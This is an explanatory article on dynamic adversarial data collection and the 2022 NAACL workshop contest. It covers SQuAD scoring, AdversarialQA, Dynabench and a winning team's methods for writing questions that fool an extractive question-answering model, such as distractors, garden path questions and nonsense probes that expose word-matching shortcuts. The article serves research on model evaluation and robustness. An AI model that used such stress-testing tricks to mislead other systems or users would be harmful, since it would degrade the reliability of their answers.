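# The 2022 Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and its question-answering contest

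## How people came to write questions against a live model

Dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC) is a way of building datasets for language models in which people write examples while a model answers them live, usually with the aim of making it fail. Researchers use the examples to train new models and test existing ones. On 14 July 2022, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) in Seattle hosted a workshop on the method, with a question-answering contest. The organisers' call for papers, *Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) Workshop at NAACL 2022* (2022), defines the method broadly enough to include cooperation, in which annotators (the people who write or label examples) use a helpful model to find interesting cases. The contest developed from the adversarial form of the method and used a task and a scoring rule that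 were then six years old.

### Answers that are already in the passage

In extractive question answering, a system reads a passage and a question and answers by selecting one continuous stretch of the passage, called a span. The best-known dataset in this format is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote its 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage defines precipitation as any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapour that "falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a place.

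The workers typed each question into a box and highlighted the answer in the text. The interface prompted them to use their own words and to ask hard questions, but no model answered their questions while they worked.

Spans are easier to grade than free text, though two careful readers will often mark slightly different ones: "monsoon trough", say, against "movement of the monsoon trough". Counting only exact matches would punish that, so Rajpurkar and colleagues also used word-overlap F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two answers share. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

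F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the system answers "New York" and the reference is "New York City". Both words in the system's answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. Swapping the two answers swaps precision and recall, so F1 stays at 0.8. Papers usually report the average F1 over all questions, multiplied by 100.

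On that scale, Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 86.8, by grading one person's answers against other people's. Their own best model scored 51.0. By 2020, RoBERTa, a language model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, had reached 93.6 on the validation questions of SQuAD 1.1, the revised version of the dataset. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives a human score of 91.2 for that version. On Stanford University's leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer, the top model eventually scored 93.2, against 89.5 for people.

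Few researchers concluded that machines now read better than people. Kiela (2022), a leading critic of fixed tests, said in the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* that either the field was finished or it had a measurement problem. There was good evidence of a measurement problem. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) examined 100 SQuAD questions by hand for *Beat the AI* and found that for 57% of them, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question, so a system could answer many questions by matching words. Other researchers had fooled question-answering models just by adding a sentence to the passage. Once scores pass the level at which people agree with each other, a further gain on the same test set may also reflect little more than a better fit to its writers' habits.

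### One round of collection

To fix this, several groups let the writers see a model's answers. An example from AdversarialQA, the dataset that came out of *Beat the AI*, shows how a round works. A writer gets a Wikipedia passage that lists organic compounds containing oxygen with their abbreviations, such as alcohols (R-OH), ethers (R-O-R) and acid anhydrides (R-CO-O-CO-R). The writer asks, "What letter does the abbreviation for acid anhydrides both begin and end in?" and highlights "R" as the answer. The model in the loop, also called the adversary model, then picks its own span from the same passage.

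Software compares the two spans by F1. In *Beat the AI*, a score above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to change the question or write another. If the score was below the threshold, the writer won and the question went forward, which is how the question about acid anhydrides got into the dataset. The threshold was set low so that "New York City" would pass where the writer had marked "New York". Entrants in the 2022 contest reported in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) that the metric also credited the model with wrong answers.

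Other people then check the questions, because an ambiguous or mistaken question will "fool" even a good model. For their validation and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer each question and kept it only if at least one of them gave the same answer as the writer. In the full version of the method, researchers then add the new examples to the training data, train a stronger model and have the writers try to fool that model in another round.

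The loop measures the model as well as producing a dataset. The model error rate (MER) is the share of submitted examples that the model gets wrong. The validated model error rate (vMER) is the share that the model gets wrong and human checkers accept as valid. If people submit 100 questions, the model misses 40 and the checkers reject 10 of those, the MER is 40% and the vMER is 30%. A lower rate means a better model, provided that the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally hard.

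The two rates can differ widely, as they did for Adversarial NLI, a dataset for a different task. Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether a sentence follows from a text, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. To build the dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a text and a target label and asked for a sentence that the model would label wrongly. One text reports that a goose ran onto a rugby field and the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the text, but the model called it neutral. The team ran three rounds and retrained the model after each. In the first round, the model appeared to be wrong on 29.7% of examples, and other people confirmed the error on only 18.3%. In the second, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so around half of the apparent errors were not confirmed.

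### Three adversaries of rising strength

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues examined whether data of this kind goes out of date as models improve. They ran the question-writing task three times, each with a stronger model in the loop, first BiDAF, a 2017 system that predates large-scale pretraining on text, then BERT, then RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD. Each run produced 12,000 questions, 10,000 of them for training, and all 36,000 cost about $27,000 in total. Crowdworkers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

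Only 8% of the answers in the set written against BiDAF were stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with 57% in SQuAD. Questions written against the stronger models more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts. The questions also became harder for people. A human validator scored 78.5 F1 on the BiDAF test questions and 73.7 on those for RoBERTa.

To see how useful the data was for training, the team trained a new copy of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and, for comparison, another on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. They then tested each copy on unseen questions from the RoBERTa run and on ordinary SQuAD questions.

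| RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions from | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no model in the loop | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| the BiDAF run | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| the BERT run | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| the RoBERTa run | 41.0 | 72.1 |

Training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, an older and weaker model, helped RoBERTa with the questions it had been getting wrong almost as much as training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 with the first set and 41.0 with the second, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. This suggests that a dataset can stay useful after the model it was written against becomes outdated.

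The result has three qualifications. First, the stronger the adversary, the less its questions prepared a model for ordinary ones, as the steady fall in the last column shows. Mixing in the full SQuAD training set removed this drawback: RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD and 45.9 on the questions written against it. Second, which questions a model fails depends partly on chance. When the team retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, its F1 on the test questions written to defeat it rose from 5.9 to 26.7. So only some of the errors the writers had found were shared by other copies of the model. Third, the benefit depended on which model was trained. BiDAF gained nothing from the questions written against it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on plain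 SQuAD.

The BiDAF set became less useful as a test sooner. RoBERTa trained on all the data combined scored 74.1 on it, within five points of the human score. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised test of whether adversarial questions generally make better training data than ordinary ones.

### Dynabench

Each of these projects had built its own collection software. In September 2020 Facebook's AI researchers opened a shared website, Dynabench, where anyone could write examples against a current model in a browser and see at once how it responded. Writers could also explain why they thought the model had failed. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe four opening tasks: question answering, NLI, hate speech detection, and sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. In a later talk, Kiela gave a sentence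 for visitors to try on the sentiment task, "I was served rather the opposite of haute cuisine."

Kiela and colleagues argue for the platform first on the grounds that fixed tests quickly become too easy. When GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was introduced in 2018, it was described as beyond current methods, but within a year models did too well on it for it to remain a useful test. A benchmark that goes through rounds, each starting from the best model available, should avoid this problem. They also argue that a fixed test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures a model's average performance, whereas anyone who puts a model into a critical system needs to know about its worst case. A person actively looking for failures comes closer to measuring that.

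By the time of the paper, the four tasks held about 268,000 examples, with validated error rates between 33% and 44%, which the team took as proof that language processing was far from solved. The paper gives a rate of 33.2% for NLI, but nearly all of those examples come from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported a verified rate of 9.5%. The two teams overlap, but they almost certainly counted different things, so a validated error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what its denominator includes.

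The paper discusses objections at length and concedes a good deal. People who are trying to trick a model write odd sentences, so the data may drift away from ordinary language use. The team proposes combining adversarial with ordinary data in both training and testing. Writers may also focus on one weakness of the current model, so that each new model fixes the latest fault but loses earlier improvements. The team therefore recommends testing on all past rounds and on good fixed test sets, much as programmers keep their old tests when they write new ones. This is sound advice, but it means that fixed test sets will always be needed.

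The hardest objection to the method is that questions chosen because they fooled a current model may not test future models in the same way. Kiela and colleagues call this "a very valid criticism" and can only suggest using several different models at once, in the hope that together they approximate later ones. They are less worried about comparing results across rounds, since machine translation researchers already accept that scores from different years' contests are not comparable. They report that creating and validating an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, against $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier NLI datasets. The extra money is well spent only if the harder examples stay useful for longer. They also admit that the method suits tasks with a checkable answer, and that judging whether a model has failed at writing free text would take more research.

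*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a review of claims that machines outperform people, repeated the earlier worries about dependence on particular models and overrepresenting rare cases. It also noted that most Dynabench tasks reported no human score. Without one, readers can't tell from a high error rate how much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

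Facebook no longer runs Dynabench. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its speed tests of AI hardware, formed a working group to develop the platform, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code page now directs visitors to MLCommons. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a contest in training language models on small amounts of text took all its entries through Dynabench because the leaderboard could stay open after the deadline. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, used the platform to connect people with six chatbots of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, for a study of user preferences. Neither project asked people to fool a model, and it is unclear whether anyone still uses the site for that in 2026. The writers of both AdversarialQA and Adversarial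 NLI worked through Mechanical Turk, which Amazon scheduled to close permanently on 30 September 2026.

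## The workshop and the rules of its contest

Most of the organizers of the 2022 workshop had helped develop the method it was about. Max Bartolo of University College London, the lead author of *Beat the AI*, chaired it with Hannah Rose Kirk, Pedro Rodriguez, Katerina Margatina, Tristan Thrush and Robin Jia. Pontus Stenetorp, Adina Williams and Douwe Kiela advised them. Six of the nine had co-written the Dynabench paper, and five had worked on the model that contestants had to fool.

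In the preface to the proceedings, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2022), the organisers list three questions they thought researchers had neglected: what would encourage people to look creatively for a model's weaknesses, how people and models can cooperate to produce the most useful data, and how their interaction can further improve models, in robustness and fairness as well as on the usual scores.

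### Talks and papers

The workshop lasted one day and was held at the Hyatt Regency in Seattle. The final programme (DADC Workshop, 2022) lists five invited talks, a talk on the best paper, an hour-long panel on the future of data collection, the contest presentations and a poster session. Williams moderated the panel, whose members were the five invited speakers, Kiela and the researcher Swabha Swayamdipta. The invited talks included a critical one by Sam Bowman of New York University, titled "Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks".

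Anna Rogers of the University of Copenhagen surveyed datasets for question answering and reading comprehension. She presented a new classification of the skills they test and discussed the ways a question can be unanswerable. Lora Aroyo of Google argued that researchers put a lot of effort into improving models but too little into improving data, and she drew on software engineering for ways to check data quality.

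The proceedings list eight papers, several of which interpret the workshop's subject loosely. Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, used no human writers. They tested four programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text, altering the text by simple rules such as removing capital letters or replacing a place name with a person's name. Performance fell sharply, which suggests that the programs relied heavily on capitals and on names they had already seen, and made little use of context.

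Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, studied words and phrases such as "most", "few" and "more than three". In one example, a passage mentions a man's last statements, one in Latin and the rest in German. Asked which language most of them were in, RoBERTa answered "Latin and German". Such expressions occur in about 10% of the items in standard NLI tests, where they lowered accuracy only slightly. They then built a set of 300 harder items, starting from examples that RoBERTa got wrong or answered with low confidence. The best model they tried scored 42.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

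GreaseVision, a system by Siddhartha Datta, Konrad Kollnig and Nigel Shadbolt, has people and software cooperate instead of compete. Users review records of what has appeared on their own screens and mark what they find harmful, according to the abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). The system can then cover or remove similar material, and researchers can use the marked examples to train models, such as hate speech detectors.

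### Track 1: writing questions

The DADC Workshop's *Call for Participation* (2022) lists three tracks, for better annotators, better training data and better models. Teams could enter any of them, and there was an overall category for the best performance across all three. Every track used extractive question answering.

Track 1, for annotators, ran on Dynabench from 2 to 22 May 2022, a week longer than the organisers first planned. The rules are in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022). Each team created an official account to use only for the contest. Team members could ask unlimited practice questions from other accounts or in the site's sandbox mode. They practised against SynQA, a question-answering model built on the language model ELECTRA-Large and trained partly on synthetic adversarial questions. The organisers used the same model in the contest, so any weakness a team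 found in practice would still be there.

The organisers added new passages for the official round, and teams were not allowed to try out questions in sandbox mode on any passage they were going to use. The site showed a team one passage at random. The team could skip it or write as many questions about it as it wanted. The official entry consisted of every question sent from the team's official account, up to the first 100, whether or not it fooled the model. Teams could not withdraw questions.

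Under this limit, a team could reword a question that the model had answered correctly, but the new version counted as another of its 100. Venelin Kovatchev, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who was about to enter, wrote to ask the organisers how teams should spread their questions over the passages. Bartolo replied that there was probably a "sweet spot" (Kovatchev, 2022, *Questions about the DADC shared task*). With each question, a team learns more about how the model handles the passage but finds it harder to think of another.

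For every question that fooled the model, the team had to explain why the model had failed. An expert then checked the questions, and the team with the highest validated model error rate (vMER) won. Dynabench normally uses this rate to evaluate models, but because all the teams faced the same model, the contest could use it to compare the teams.

A team's score is a rough measure of its skill. Teams saw different passages and could skip any that looked unpromising, so scores also depended on luck and patience. A hundred questions is also a small sample. If a team fools the model 60% of the time in the long run, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The gap between two such teams has a standard error of about 7 points, so one could easily finish 10 points ahead by chance. The uncertainty grows if a team writes several questions about the same passage,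 because a passage that works for one trick may also work for the others.

### What counted as a valid question

The simplest way to fool an extractive model is to ask a question it has no means of answering or to mark a strange answer as correct. Most of the validity rules prohibit shortcuts of this kind.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The passage contains only one valid answer. | The model gives a correct answer but loses because the writer had another in mind. |
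| The writer marks the shortest span that answers the question. | The writer pads the answer until a correct short one looks wrong. |
| One continuous span answers the question, and the answer is not yes or no. | The writer asks for something that no extractive model can produce. |
| A reader needs only the passage and common sense. | The question defeats most people too, because it takes expert knowledge. |
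| The question is about what the passage says, not how it is laid out. | The writer asks for, say, the third word in the passage. |
| Fooling questions about the same passage all have different answers. | The writer rewords one successful question to score again. |

The rule about the shortest span matters because of how the site scores answers. In the SQuAD passage on precipitation, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Suppose a writer instead marks "water vapour that falls under gravity", and the model answers "gravity". Precision is 1 because the model's one word is in the marked answer, but recall is 1/6 because the marked answer has six words. F1 is then 2/7, or about 29%. That is below the 40% threshold, so the site would count the model as fooled even though its answer was right.

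Bartolo told Kovatchev that teams could ask questions that took several steps of reasoning, such as who is the father of someone's father, as long as the answer was a single stretch of text. The rule against repeats applied only within a passage, so a team that found a reliable trick could use it on dozens of passages. This would help the team's score but make the collected questions less varied, which mattered because the organisers planned to use them as a test.

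Under the rules, a valid question is one that the model gets wrong and "a sufficiently well-trained human answers correctly". How much training is sufficient is a matter of judgement, which the organisers planned to leave to a single expert validator. By contrast, three more people had tried to answer each AdversarialQA test question. If the site marked a wrong answer from the model as correct, teams could object by putting the word MODELFOOLED at the start of their explanation.

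### Track 2: choosing training data

In Track 2, teams competed to assemble training data. Each team had to submit 10,000 training examples in SQuAD format by 13 June. Teams could write the examples themselves, pay crowdworkers, generate them with a model or select them from existing datasets. The organisers supplied datasets and question-generating models to start from. Because every team submitted the same number of examples and the organisers did all the training, a team could win only by having better examples.

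For each team, the organisers would train five ELECTRA-Large models on the submitted data. The models would use standard settings and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Training several models made sense because chance had made a large difference to RoBERTa's scores in *Beat the AI*.

The organisers would then test the models on questions from Track 1 and give the team the median F1 of its best three, which is the second-best score of the five. This rule stops one lucky run or a couple of failed runs from deciding a team's result, but it favours data that gives erratic results. A team whose models scored 20, 25, 30, 48 and 50 would get 48 and beat a team whose five models all scored 45. Someone training a single model would do better on average with the second team's data.

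Entrants could not see the test questions. The organisers planned to give them the test passages so that they could keep these out of their training data, and would remove any examples that overlapped substantially. When Kovatchev asked whether teams would have some of the questions to check their progress, Bartolo said they would have to work "blind". He suggested using the development questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA, which he expected to be the closest match.

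### How the tracks fitted together

The organisers planned to use the questions from all the Track 1 teams, once checked and cleaned, as a common test for the data in Track 2 and the models in Track 3. The test would be new, so nobody could have trained on it, and Track 2 would show what sort of data prepares a model for it.

A team that entered both tracks had an advantage in Track 2. It already knew 100 of the questions, and it had three weeks between the end of Track 1 and the Track 2 deadline to collect training examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found. No rule forbade this, and the method is supposed to work by finding weaknesses and then training against them. But a high score in Track 2 could have come partly from knowing the test.

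The test would also have been small. Ten teams would have supplied at most 1,000 questions, fewer after the expert's rejections, and the organisers needed some of these to choose which saved version of each model to use. The rules are also unclear about whether the test would include questions that the SynQA model had answered correctly. If it excluded them, the organisers would be grading ELECTRA-Large models only on questions that another ELECTRA-Large model had already failed.

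Track 3, for better models, probably never ran. The organisers gave it a deadline of 3 June in both their first call and the DADC Workshop's *Second Call for Participation* (2022). When they revised the dates, they moved the Track 2 deadline to 13 June and listed none for Track 3. The task page has no instructions for Track 3, although it still mentions that the Track 1 questions would serve as the track's test. The final programme includes better models among the contest's aims, and *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, a paper by entrants, lists them as one of the contest's three parts. But there is no sign of a Track 3 entry, a result or an announcement that the track was cancelled.

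### The results

The organisers planned to announce the results on 17 June but postponed the announcement until the workshop. Three teams each had a ten-minute slot there: Fireworks, with members from the language-software company Explosion and the University of Arizona; Longhorns, from the University of Texas at Austin; and Supersamplers.

A team could be on the programme without having won. In April, Bartolo told Damian Romero of Fireworks that the winners of each track would give a short talk (mailing-list exchange with Romero, 2022). By July, the organisers were offering a talk to every team with an accepted contest paper (reply to Romero, 2022, *Accepted papers*). Fireworks and Longhorns both had accepted papers. Supersamplers have no paper in the proceedings, so they may have been on the programme because they won Track 2, but this is a guess.

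Both papers describe Track 1 entries and give figures from before the expert's check. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, report that Longhorns were in first place with a model error rate of 62%, pending validation. The papers had only unvalidated figures because their final versions were due on 27 June, more than two weeks before the organisers announced the results. Longhorns may well have kept their lead, but the validated rate decided the contest, and it can be much lower than the unvalidated rate, as it was in Adversarial NLI.

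The organisers do not appear to have published an overview of the contest, the validated error rates or the Track 2 scores, so there seems to be no public evidence about which 10,000 examples train the best model. The Track 1 questions do not seem to be available as a dataset either, although every team had to agree to their public release. The contest did produce two detailed accounts of how people tried to fool a model.

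The organisers had hoped to extend the contest to other language tasks in later years, but there seems to have been no second workshop. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the field's conference papers, lists only the 2022 proceedings on its page for the workshop.

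## The winning entry by linguists at the University of Texas

Longhorns, a team of twelve at the University of Texas at Austin, led Track 1 with a 62% error rate, pending validation. Five members were in the linguistics department and the rest were in computer science, engineering and the school of information, but the team's approach came from linguistics. Researchers who study how people process language have long collected sentences that are grammatical but hard to follow, and the team expected such sentences to be hard for a machine too.

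### From a long list to seven strategies

As Kovatchev and colleagues describe, the team first listed features of language and reasoning that a strong model might get wrong, taking many of them from earlier tests of language systems. Some concern the meanings of single words. For example, every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. If John marries Mary, then Mary marries John, but if John loves Mary, she may not love him. Others concern grammar. For example, "John broke the vase" implies that the vase broke, but not that John did. In "I saw two men with a telescope in the park", either the men or the speaker could have the telescope.

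Negation takes many forms, from "not" and "never" to "unfinished", "refuse to" and "I wish I had a boat", which implies that the speaker has none. The list also covers people's beliefs, such as Maria's idea of why Sandra is leaving, which may differ from the real reason. Other items require reasoning as well as knowledge of language, such as working out who would be champion if the loser of a final had won it. The last items are distractors, extra material in the question that either points to a particular wrong answer or only makes the question longer and more complicated.

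The members divided up the list and tried the items on the model in pilot tests. For each item they measured the model's error rate on a small sample and noted how often a passage allowed the trick. Frequency mattered because Dynabench chose the passages at random, so even a trick that always worked was of little use if few passages allowed it. To keep the contest fair, the team ran its pilots either before the official window opened or after it had submitted its questions, when the results could no longer influence the entry.

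The model handled most types of question on the list surprisingly well, and only a few strategies consistently fooled it more than half the time. For the official entry, the team concentrated on seven strategies: distractors, numerical reasoning, temporal reasoning, garden path questions (which lead the reader to expect a different question), complex coreference (working out who or what a word such as "their" refers to), list manipulation and common sense.

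Between one and about ten team members worked on each official question, and everyone present had to agree on it. They spent five to ten minutes on a passage and became faster over time. They sometimes skipped passages that were too simple, covered a very well-known subject or contained no plausible wrong answers. They wrote several questions for promising passages.

### What the model did with nonsense

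The team suspected that the model often reached the right answer without understanding the question. To find out how, they asked it questions that had no right answer. One passage is about a computer game that the BBC revived on its Radio 4 website in September 2004 to mark the first broadcast of a radio series called the Tertiary Phase. The team copied most of the sentence about the revival into the question box and put Tweedledum and Tweedledee at both ends, so the result was not an English sentence. The model answered "the Tertiary Phase", the words that follow the copied part in the passage. Kovatchev and colleagues conclude that when the model is unsure, it finds the part of the passage that most resembles the question and returns the words beside it.

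The other shortcut relies on the type of question. The team gave the model a passage about Stephen Austin, a colonizer of Texas, and asked who won the 1997 Golden Globe for best actor. The model answered "Stephen Austin". It had apparently learned that a "who" question needs a person and a "how many" question needs a number. Short passages often mention only one or two people, so picking any person from the passage often gives the right answer.

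These tests are suggestive, but they don't prove that the model treats sensible questions the same way as silly ones. It had to return a span for every question, and the human-written questions in its training data, from SQuAD 1.1 and AdversarialQA, all have an answer in the passage, so it had never learned to leave a question unanswered. Its mistakes on sensible questions are better evidence, because several are just what the shortcuts would produce.

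The team used both shortcuts in the official round. When a passage contained several possible answers of the right type, they worded the question to steer the model towards a wrong one. When it contained only one, they rephrased the question to make the shortcuts harder to use.

### Six questions that fooled it

One passage describes discs of dust around other stars. Wide belts have radii of more than 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Narrow belts have radii of 20 to 30 AU and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with sharp boundaries but a radius of 80 to 90 AU. The model answered "narrow belts", although a radius above 50 AU makes the belt wide. The question repeats the passage's description of narrow belts almost word for word and changes only the numbers, so it combines a distractor with numerical reasoning.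 A careful reader might hesitate too, since the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow belts.

The team marked only "wide" as the answer. If they had marked "wide belts", it would have shared one of its two words with the model's answer, "narrow belts". The F1 score would have been 50%, above the site's 40% threshold, so the site would have counted the model's answer as correct.

A garden path sentence leads the reader to expect one structure but has another. The team's short example is "Who is the director of the movie directing?", which reads like a question about the director's name until the last word. In the passage for the official question, the singer Dion recalls that Buddy Holly approached him, Valens and Richardson about joining a flight. Until its last word, the question reads like one about whom Holly approached along with Valens and Richardson, which would be Dion.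 The last word turns it into a question about who calls that person, so the correct answer is Holly, but the model answered "Dion".

In a passage on the Harry Potter books, the four founders of Hogwarts worry about how the school will sort its students after "their deaths". The team asked, "The wizards who started Hogwarts were worried about whose death?" To answer "the founders", a reader has to connect "their" with the people who are worrying. The model answered "Godric Gryffindor", a name from the same sentence. Gryffindor was one of the four, so this answer is partly correct.

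**The Opry on an unmentioned date.** The Opry, a live radio show in Nashville, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. The team asked, "Which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, 1935?" That date isn't in the passage, but it falls between the two moves, so the show must have been at the Hillsboro. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", which appears in the passage next to 13 June 1936, a date that differs by one digit. Of the six errors, this one best fits the word-matching shortcut.

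A passage says that the composer Aaron Copland was excited to be near the new French music of "Ravel, Roussel, and Satie, as well as Les six". The passage names three members of Les six, then says in the next sentence that Webern, Berg and Bartók "also impressed him". The team asked which nine composers Copland was excited to be close to and marked everything from "Ravel" to "Bartók" as the answer, a span that runs across two sentences. The model gave only "Ravel, Roussel, and Satie".

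The model's answer is incomplete, but the team's is doubtful too. Les six had six members, which with Ravel, Roussel and Satie already makes nine composers, the nine whose music excited Copland according to the passage. The choice of answer also decided who won. The marked answer has 21 words, including all four of the model's, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 21), or 32%, and the site counted the model as fooled. Against the nine-word answer ending at "Les six", F1 would have been 2 × 4 / (4 + 9), or 62%, and the model would have won. An expert validator could reasonably have rejected this question.

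According to a passage on Boeing aircraft, the 737-200 is a 737-100 with a longer fuselage, and the 737-200C (C for cargo) can switch between carrying passengers and freight. The team asked what feature, besides a longer fuselage, one would expect of a 737-300C under the same naming system. The correct answer is the ability to switch between passengers and freight. The model's answer was the automatic wheel brakes, a feature of another version, the 737-200 Advanced.

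### Which strategies were common, and what is missing

The team could use some strategies much more often than others. The table shows what Kovatchev and colleagues say about each one.

| Strategy | What the passage needs | How often usable | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Several people, places or numbers of the type the question asks for | Frequently | Among the most successful |
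| Garden path questions | Little; a wide variety of texts will do | More often than numerical or temporal reasoning | The model could often handle them |
| Coreference | Several people or things and a potentially ambiguous reference | Relatively infrequently | Not stated |
| Numerical reasoning | Numbers to compare or calculate with | Less often than garden path questions | Not stated |
| Temporal reasoning | Several dates tied to different events | Rarely | Very successful |
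| List manipulation | A suitable list | Relatively infrequently | Not stated |
| Common sense | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Distractors worked best when the passage mentioned many people and the right answer was a minor one, such as a director named once in a passage about an actor. The other team with a published paper, Fireworks, had less success with them. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* describes a model that usually picked the right name even with several others nearby. Longhorns may have had more success because they often combined distractors with another strategy, as in the belt question.

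The paper doesn't give the size of the pilot samples, or error rates for the individual strategies in either the pilots or the official round. These gaps matter because the examples alone can't establish Kovatchev and colleagues' conclusion that the model is weak in the specific abilities their questions require, such as coreference and numerical and temporal reasoning. In the belt question, the model may have failed to compare 80 with 50, or the copied phrase may have drawn it to the wrong belt before any comparison. Asking the question again without the copied phrase would help separate the two explanations.

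The developers of SynQA had already tested some individual skills of a version of the model built on RoBERTa-Large. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives its failure rates on CheckList, a set of very short texts made from templates. Given a text saying that John is bothered by Kayla and bothers Nicole, the model got questions such as "Who is bothered by John?" wrong 90.8% of the time. But given a text saying that Taylor became an artist before Christopher did, it almost never failed to identify who became one last. A model of this kind could therefore put two events in order, at least in simple sentences. The related model probably got the Opry question wrong for another reason, perhaps because the dates nearly matched.

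The paper has no human baseline. The contest rules required that people be able to answer every valid question correctly. The team believed that people would answer its questions slowly but correctly if given enough time, but nobody tested this before the paper appeared. Human answers let researchers separate questions that only machines get wrong from bad questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2025) proposes a measure that does this and applies it using 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models.

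### Why 62% and not 8.8%

The year before the contest, crowdworkers had tried to fool the RoBERTa version of SynQA on Dynabench. The 32 workers' individual success rates averaged 8.8%, counting only errors that an expert confirmed. Across all 820 questions, the rate was 6.7%.

Longhorns faced an ELECTRA model that was, if anything, stronger than the RoBERTa model, so the difference between the models doesn't explain the gap. On the hardest part of AdversarialQA, the questions written against RoBERTa, the ELECTRA model used in the contest scored 61.0 F1 and the RoBERTa model scored 58.0.

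The lack of validation explains some of the gap between 62% and 8.8%. In the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, human checkers confirmed 62% and 49% of the apparent errors. At those rates, Longhorns' score would fall from 62% to between 30% and 38%. The expert would have had to reject about 53 of the 62 successful questions to bring the score down to 8.8%. The composers question is doubtful and the belt question debatable, but the other four examples look sound, so it seems unlikely that the expert would have rejected that many.

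Fireworks, a second team of specialists, faced the same model under the same rules. Its three annotators had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They fooled the model on 45 of their 100 questions before verification, and thought that the site had wrongly credited the model on another ten. Even without those ten, they did at least five times as well as the crowdworkers. Most of the gap must therefore come from the several advantages that the two specialist teams shared.

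Expertise is the teams' obvious advantage over the crowdworkers, and the one that Longhorns emphasise. But both teams could also practise on the model without limit before the contest, while the crowdworkers had an introduction to the interface and could then write at most 50 questions each. Both teams also skipped passages, though neither reports how many. This could have made a large difference, because Longhorns found most of the passages short and simple, with few names, and a team that skipped many of these would have been testing the model on the harder ones. Both teams had all of these advantages, so the contest can't show how much each one contributed.

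The teams also spent longer on their questions than the crowdworkers, who averaged 113 seconds per question. Crowdworkers earned $0.20 for each question, plus a $0.50 bonus if it fooled the model and passed the check. At their average pace, they earned about $1.07 in ten minutes before bonuses, while a worker who spent ten minutes on a single question would have earned $0.70 at most. Longhorns, who were trying to win a contest, spent about ten minutes on some passages, sometimes with ten people in the discussion.

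Group work probably mattered less. Longhorns had the impression that larger groups did better because they produced a wider range of ideas, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Fireworks fooled the model on 21 of the 49 questions (43%) that members wrote alone and 24 of the 51 (47%) they wrote in groups of two or three. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the result may not apply to groups of ten.

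Paid workers, who spent about two minutes per question, fooled the model 8.8% of the time. A practised team fooled it 62% of the time, before checking, on passages the team had chosen. Neither figure measures how often the model would fail ordinary users.

### Newer models on similar questions

The contest model could only answer by selecting a stretch of text. Current chatbots write their own answers, so they can gather nine names from different sentences or reply that a passage has no information about the Golden Globes. This makes the list questions and the nonsense tests somewhat easier. There seem to be no published results for recent models on the Longhorns questions, so the evidence has to come from similar tests.

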